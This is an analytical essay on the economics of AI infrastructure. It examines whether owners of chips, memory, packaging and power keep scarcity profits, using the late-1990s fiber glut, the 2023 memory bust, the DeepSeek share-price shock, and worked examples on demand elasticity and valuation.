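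Announced capacity is often much larger than operating capacity, and adding up announcements means assuming that every project will be finished on time. The IEA's satellite count covers 93 large AI data centers, which had 17 gigawatts of capacity in September 2026 and will have about 50 gigawatts once they are complete. New Carlisle was just over half finished in November. Meta's Hyperion site should eventually have 1.6 gigawatts of computing equipment, but Epoch AI didn't expect it to have any computing power in December 2026.

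Adding up only the sites that are running gives too low a total, because no list is complete. When Epoch AI began tracking large data centers in 2025, its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing power. By September 2026, the list had grown to 86 sites with 44%. A chart of the listed total would therefore reflect the list's wider coverage as well as growth in AI computing power.

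Capacity also differs from consumption. Gigawatts measure the rate at which equipment can draw energy, and terawatt-hours measure the energy it uses over time. The IEA's 1,000 terawatt-hours, spread over a year, are an average of 114 gigawatts. The IEA expects about 240 gigawatts of capacity in 2030, so the average data center would use slightly less than half of its capacity. Experts told Epoch AI in 2024 that data centers typically used 40–50% of their rated capacity. Comparing the 114 gigawatts with RAND's 327 would exaggerate the disagreement, since the first figure is average use and the second is capacity.

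The size of a data center is a poor guide to the size of the training run inside it. A site with a million H100-equivalents could do about 8 × 10^27 FLOP in 120 days at 40% utilization, some 80 times as much as a recent leading run. Most of that capacity goes to experiments and to serving users, often for several companies at once. SpaceX's Colossus 2, for example, runs work for SpaceX, its coding tool Cursor, and Anthropic.

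## What can take the gain away from owners

Scarcity rent lasts only as long as the shortage, and a shortage can end while demand is still growing. The owners of chip factories, memory factories and power plants are therefore not certain to profit, even if AI needs anything like the 253 gigawatts of new capacity that the trend gives for 2030. The builders of fiber-optic networks had even more impressive forecasts in the late 1990s, and many of them went bankrupt even though internet traffic kept doubling every year.

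### Too much fiber

*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the start of the telecom boom to 1997, after new technology and deregulation had opened the industry to newcomers, and the bust to 2000. New companies spent at least $50 billion on cables. One of them, Level 3, planned to cut its prices by about half every year and expected each cut to triple demand, which would have raised its revenue by 50% a year.

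Prices did fall about that fast. The Los Angeles Times' *Telecom's Fiber Pipe Dream* (2002) reports that a link between New York and London cost about $14 million upfront in 1997 and $350,000 in 2002, a drop of 97.5%. But Odlyzko estimates in *What caused the telecom crash* that demand grew only about fourfold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, far less than if it had tripled each year. Over the same four years, companies increased the amount of long-distance fiber fivefold, and better equipment let each strand carry about 100 times as much data, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold.

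Forecasters had made two mistakes. Internet traffic grew tenfold in 1995 and again in 1996, and they assumed that it would continue at such a pace, when it soon went back to doubling every year. They also applied the internet's growth rate to the whole network. In 1997, the internet used only about 10% of the bandwidth on US long-distance networks. Private data lines used 45% and were growing 40% a year, and voice calls used the other 45% and were growing 10%. Four years at these rates give:

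0.10 × 2^4 + 0.45 × 1.4^4 + 0.45 × 1.1^4 = 1.6 + 1.7 + 0.7 = 4.0

Another bottleneck, slow home connections, held demand back. Fewer than 10% of American homes had a fast connection, so most people couldn't use the cheap long-distance capacity to watch films, as the builders had hoped they would.

Deseret News reported in 2001 that only 5% of the fiber in the ground was active, and average lease prices on long routes had fallen 70% in two years. Some in the industry denied that there was a glut. Carriers objected that the count should leave out "dark" strands, which had no equipment to send light through them, and Light Reading describes fiber makers saying that supply and demand for lit fiber were much closer to balance. But anyone with dark fiber could light it if prices rose, which limited what owners could charge.

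Bankruptcy didn't remove the fiber capacity either. A bankrupt operator could write off its debts, keep its network in service and charge even less than before. The same could happen to a company that borrowed too much to build data centers. An AI glut might clear faster, since accelerators become outdated in a few years and fiber lasts for decades, but accelerator owners would also have less time to wait for a recovery. Power plants and grid connections last longer than accelerators, as fiber does.

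### The memory bust of 2023

Memory makers went through a bust just before the present boom. In the year to August 2023, Micron's revenue fell from $30.8 billion to $15.5 billion, according to its *Increasing demand and disciplined supply improving industry outlook* (2023). Its production costs stayed at about $17 billion, so its gross margin fell from 45% to −9%, and a profit of $8.7 billion became a loss of $5.8 billion. SK Hynix went from an operating profit of 6.8 trillion won in 2022 to a loss of 7.7 trillion in 2023.

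At first, the AI boom made things worse for memory makers. *The AI Bullwhip* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that companies postponed buying ordinary servers to pay for accelerators, and server shipments fell 22% in 2023. Memory makers already had excess stock from the pandemic, and cut production by up to 40%. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Causing a Memory Shortage*, they were still expanding cautiously at the start of 2026 because they remembered these losses. The bust therefore helped cause the later shortage and its profits.

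The chip analyst Jim Handy expects the cycle to repeat. In The Korea Times' *AI spending binge puts Samsung, SK at risk of memory price collapse* (2026), he warns that gross margins could fall from above 80% to near zero within about two quarters. If costs stayed the same, the average price would have to fall by about four fifths for that to happen. SK Hynix's revenue more than quadrupled in the year to September 2026, mostly because prices rose, so reversing that year's price increase would produce nearly all of the fall.

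### Are customers ordering too much?

A customer who needs 100 servers in a shortage may order 100 from each of three suppliers, hoping one will deliver. The suppliers see orders for 300 and start expanding. When deliveries improve, the customer cancels 200. Tunguz describes a similar pattern, the bullwhip effect, in which a sudden rise in demand leads to a much larger, later reaction among companies further up the supply chain. *The AI infrastructure paradox* (Forss, 2026) calls announced demand a poor guide to durable investment.

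Suppliers themselves have worried that customers are ordering more than they need. In February 2026, La Opinión's *¿Burbuja de pedidos en RAM?* reported that the three large memory makers were asking customers who would use the chips and whether they needed so many. Dagens PS's *AI-yran får sig en törn* reports that memory makers' shares fell that summer after Meta talked of selling compute it didn't need. That fall, Microsoft withdrew from a British data center project.

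But many customers have accepted terms that would make little sense if they planned to cancel. tportal's *U ovu industriju ulažu se bilijuni, ali svi strahuju od istog scenarija* reports that large buyers of memory often pay in advance and agree to minimum prices. An analyst in The Business Times' *Memory titans test AI demand while bubble fears transfix markets* estimates that five-year agreements cover more than 70% of the memory that Samsung and SK Hynix plan to make in 2027. Rising rents for accelerators are also good evidence of real demand, because whoever rents a chip pays for every hour, but they don't rule out hoarding. Some customers refused to give up accelerators in early 2026, perhaps because they feared they couldn't get them back.

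Most of the orders are probably genuine, as most orders for fiber were, but a customer can want more capacity than its future revenue will pay for. A minimum price protects the seller only if the buyer stays solvent.

Suppliers of new equipment can also lose sales while AI is still growing. If AI capacity starts at 100 gigawatts and grows 75% in a year, they sell equipment for 75 gigawatts. If growth slows to 30% the next year, they sell equipment for 52.5 gigawatts, 30% less. A factory built for continued fast growth would be partly idle. Owners of accelerators that are already running would be less exposed, since customers would still be using more compute than ever.

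Growth in compute may have to slow for lack of money. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forum post, calculates that the cost of the largest training system would reach $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030 if it kept rising at the recent rate. According to the post, the 2030 cost would be out of reach unless AI had become an enormous commercial success. If budgets stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as chips became cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.55-fold.

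New supply alone seems less likely to cause a memory glut soon. SK Hynix plans to double its capacity in five years, which is growth of only about 15% a year. Kwon Seok-joon, a professor in Seoul, told the Financial Times that the market could be oversupplied by 2028 or 2029, but only if demand for AI weakens. Analysts at the investment bank Macquarie expect the shortage to continue, and one at Citigroup thinks the memory boom could last nine years.

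### When another input becomes the bottleneck

An owner can lose scarcity rent even while selling more. Suppose that each year the industry can package enough chips for 20 gigawatts, connect 24 gigawatts of power and make enough memory for 28. Packaging is the bottleneck, so its owners can charge far above their costs. If they expand to 30 gigawatts, power limits the industry to 24. Packaging companies then sell 20% more but have 6 gigawatts of unused capacity. If they compete for orders, the price of packaging falls toward their costs and the rent goes to the owners of power.

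Since 2023, the main concern has moved roughly from packaging to power to memory, though the shortages overlapped. Tunguz adds that CPUs, the processors in ordinary servers, became scarce in late 2025 because AI agents use them to run code and tools. A training cluster has about one CPU for every eight GPUs, and agents are pushing the ratio toward one to one. Hard disks also became scarce in 2026.

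The earlier owners have had very different results. TSMC's gross margin has risen even though it expanded packaging, because it also makes the advanced wafers that then became scarce. H100 owners did worse for a while. Tunguz puts on-demand rents above $9 an hour in 2023, but a one-year contract paid only $1.70 an hour by October 2025. The two prices aren't directly comparable, since customers pay more for flexibility, but much of the early premium had clearly gone. Rents recovered when demand overtook supply again.

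Owners of power plants in the PJM region still receive the maximum capacity price, even though the bottleneck has shifted to memory. Makers of turbines and transformers have years of orders, but they are adding production lines that Tunguz expects to open in 2027 and 2028. He thinks the suppliers with the longest lead times would have the most excess capacity if demand fell. Nvidia still has a margin close to 75%, though it expects to lose a few points to its suppliers. A company can apparently keep its income after the bottleneck moves if it controls more than one scarce input or has a product that customers would prefer even without a shortage.

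### The DeepSeek shock

In January 2025, investors feared that AI would need far fewer chips after DeepSeek released a model that rivaled the leading American ones and said it had trained its models much more efficiently. On January 27, Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss of any company up to then, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*.

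The table shows how far the losses spread. The figures for chip companies come from Fortune (2025), those for Vistra and Vertiv from Benzinga's *7 AI Infrastructure Stocks Plunge Over 20%* (2025), and those for Constellation and GE Vernova from Tucker-Smith's *Energy Stocks Linked to AI Boom Dragged Lower by DeepSeek*.

| Company | Main business | Fall in share price |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Accelerators | 17% |
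| Broadcom | Chip design | Over 19% |
| TSMC | Chip production | Over 15% |
| ASML | EUV tools | Nearly 8% |
| Vertiv | Data center power and cooling | 30% |
| Vistra | Power plants | 28% |
| Constellation | Power plants | 17% by late morning |
| GE Vernova | Turbines | About 20% by late morning |

Shares in some power and cooling companies fell further than Nvidia's, although DeepSeek's methods had nothing to do with power plants. Power plant owners were exposed because the expected shortage of electricity depended on the expected number of chips. Vistra's shares had also risen 257% in 2024, so their price already reflected a lot of optimism.

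The feared collapse in spending didn't happen. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent an estimated $407 billion on capital investment in 2025, and by March 2026 Patel was forecasting $600 billion for that year. But investors were right that AI was becoming much cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In one of their examples, the cost of answering PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

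The cost falls by about 66% a quarter when a level of performance is new, and by 32% a quarter after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the 13-fold decline would come from shrinking profit margins rather than from using fewer chips. Other estimates differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the yearly decline was about 3-fold on one set of math problems and 24.5-fold on another.

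### When cheaper AI increases demand for chips

Whether better algorithms raise or lower demand for chips depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly customers respond to a lower price. If algorithms become *e* times as efficient and customers get the whole saving, the price falls to 1/*e* and they buy *e*^ε times as many results. Each result needs 1/*e* as many chips, so:

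Chips needed, compared with before = *e*^(ε − 1)

Forethought estimates that algorithms double in efficiency every six months, which is a fourfold gain in a year. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers would buy eight times as many results and need twice as many chips. With an elasticity of 0.5, they would buy twice as many results and need half as many chips. An elasticity of exactly 1 would leave demand for chips unchanged.

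Level 3's plan required demand to triple whenever the price halved, an elasticity of about 1.6. If the price of long-distance capacity halved every year while demand grew 41% a year (fourfold in four years), the elasticity was only about 0.5. Even 0.5 is a high estimate, because it assumes that lower prices caused all the growth.

AI companies' spending has so far favored the owners of compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to a yearly rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. This growth is only partly a response to lower prices. Models also became good enough for work they couldn't do before, and investors paid for much of the research. Both raise demand for compute at a given price, which helps its owners in the same way.

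Demand could respond much less to falling prices if AI became a small part of a task's cost. Suppose a company pays $1 for an AI system to draft a contract and $9 for a lawyer to check it. If the AI cost falls 13-fold, the total falls from $10 to $9.08. If the whole saving came from needing fewer chips, it would take 13 times as many contracts to keep the same number of chips busy, and few companies will want that many more for a 9% discount. The lawyer limits demand here, as the slow home connection did in the telecom bust. Demand would grow much more if AI could also do the checking.

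A developer might also keep the saving instead of lowering its prices. Customers then have no reason to buy more, so the developer needs fewer chips and its profit grows at the expense of the chips' owners. Competition between developers makes this hard to sustain, as the fast decline in prices suggests.

### Customers who make or finance their own supply

A large customer can avoid paying Nvidia's margin by designing its own chips, as Google does. In the discussion under *Slowdown After 2028*, one participant estimates that data centers would cost 30–60% less without most of Nvidia's margin. The upper end seems slightly high. Another participant puts an H100 installation at about $49,000 per chip, of which $33,800 is for the server. If three quarters of the server's price were margin, close to Nvidia's overall average, removing it would cut the cost of the installation by 52%. The true saving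 is lower, because other companies supply some of the server's parts and a customer that designs its own chip must pay for the design work.

Such a saving happens only once. At the usual rate of improvement in computing per dollar, a 60% lower cost equals a little under three years of progress. Google's chips also still depend on most of the same supply chain, including TSMC's wafers and high-bandwidth memory, so TSMC and the memory makers can charge Google instead of Nvidia. While wafers are scarce, a good design isn't enough to get chips made, as Google found when TSMC had few wafers to spare.

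Customers can weaken a bottleneck in their supply chain by sharing the risk of new factories. A memory maker that fears another slump like the one in 2023 may build a factory if a customer pays in advance and guarantees a minimum price. The added capacity would eventually lower prices for everyone, including the customer's competitors who took no risk, so the customer usually wants the new supply reserved for itself.

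The investor dcahn argues that very high profits at bottleneck companies will always attract attempts to compete with them or replace their products. In *The Great AI Irony*, dcahn compares today's AI systems to mainframe computers, which engineers eventually replaced with smaller, cheaper machines. The comparison does not show when such a change would happen, and an owner can earn a great deal before competitors build a factory or invent a replacement.

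### Profits and share prices

A company can earn record profits while the people who bought its shares lose money. Suppose investors learn that a shortage will bring a company an extra $10 billion at the end of each of the next three years. If they want a return of 10% a year, that income is worth:

10/1.1 + 10/1.1² + 10/1.1³ = $24.9 billion

The company's market value rises by that much as soon as the news spreads. If the shortage lasts the expected three years, someone who buys afterward earns an ordinary 10% a year. If it lasts five years, the extra profits are worth $37.9 billion, and the buyer gains from the $13 billion that others didn't expect. If it lasts only two, the extra profits are worth $17.4 billion, and the buyer loses money even though the company made $20 billion more than usual.

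The Business Times cites an estimate that the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix will make a combined operating profit of 1,571 trillion won in 2026 and 2027, about twice what they made in the previous 26 years. Yet by October 2026, both companies' shares had fallen by roughly half from their June highs. People who bought in June correctly expected high profits but overestimated what other investors would pay for the shares a few months later. The October prices were low compared with current profits, which suggests that investors already expected the next downturn. Someone who bought at those prices would do well if the downturn came later than others expected, but could still lose money if it came sooner.

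The DeepSeek shock also shows how much an owner's gain depends on when they bought. Vistra's shares rose about 5.9-fold over 2023 and 2024. Ignoring price changes in the first weeks of 2025, someone who bought at the start of 2023 still had more than four times their money after the crash, while someone who bought on the last trading day before the crash lost 28% in a day.

The date is hard to guess because it depends on what other investors believe as well as on factories and power lines. dcahn cites John Maynard Keynes's remark that investors can make more money by predicting other investors than by judging businesses.

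### Could AI end the shortage it causes?

Very capable AI would increase demand for chips and power, but it might also help people supply them faster. It could plan factories, prepare permit applications, find faults in a production line or design chips that need fewer EUV steps. Epoch AI expects digital research to advance more than physical research by 2030, which it says would create strong incentives to speed up whatever was still slow.

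The factories and their machines would still have to be built. Take a chip factory with a lead time of 30 months, made up of 6 for planning and permits, 18 for construction and installing tools, and 6 for bringing production up to speed. If AI makes planning ten times as fast and halves the last stage, the lead time is:

0.6 + 18 + 3 = 21.6 months

That is a useful 28% reduction, but the shortage still lasts almost two years. Shortening the 18 months would take more of the tools that ASML and its suppliers can make only slowly. It would also take more construction workers or capable robots, and robots need factories of their own.

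A shorter shortage can be more profitable for existing owners. Say an accelerator would earn $1 an hour above its costs during a 30-month shortage. If AI doubles that to $2 but ends the shortage after 21.6 months, the owner earns 44% more in total. The owner would lose out only if AI cut the length of the shortage by more than half.

Investors who expect construction to become much faster might also delay projects today, which could prolong the shortage. A chip factory may need many years of good prices to repay its cost, and few investors would want to finish one just before competitors learned to build one in half the time.

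Better software could end the scarcity of chips much sooner than new factories could, because a new algorithm can run on existing accelerators within days. If AI made software progress ten times as fast, the efficiency of algorithms would double about every 18 days and rise about a millionfold in a year. The same chips would then stay as scarce as before only if demand for AI work also grew about a millionfold. Larger models and automated research could use a lot of the added capacity, but nobody knows whether demand could grow that fast.
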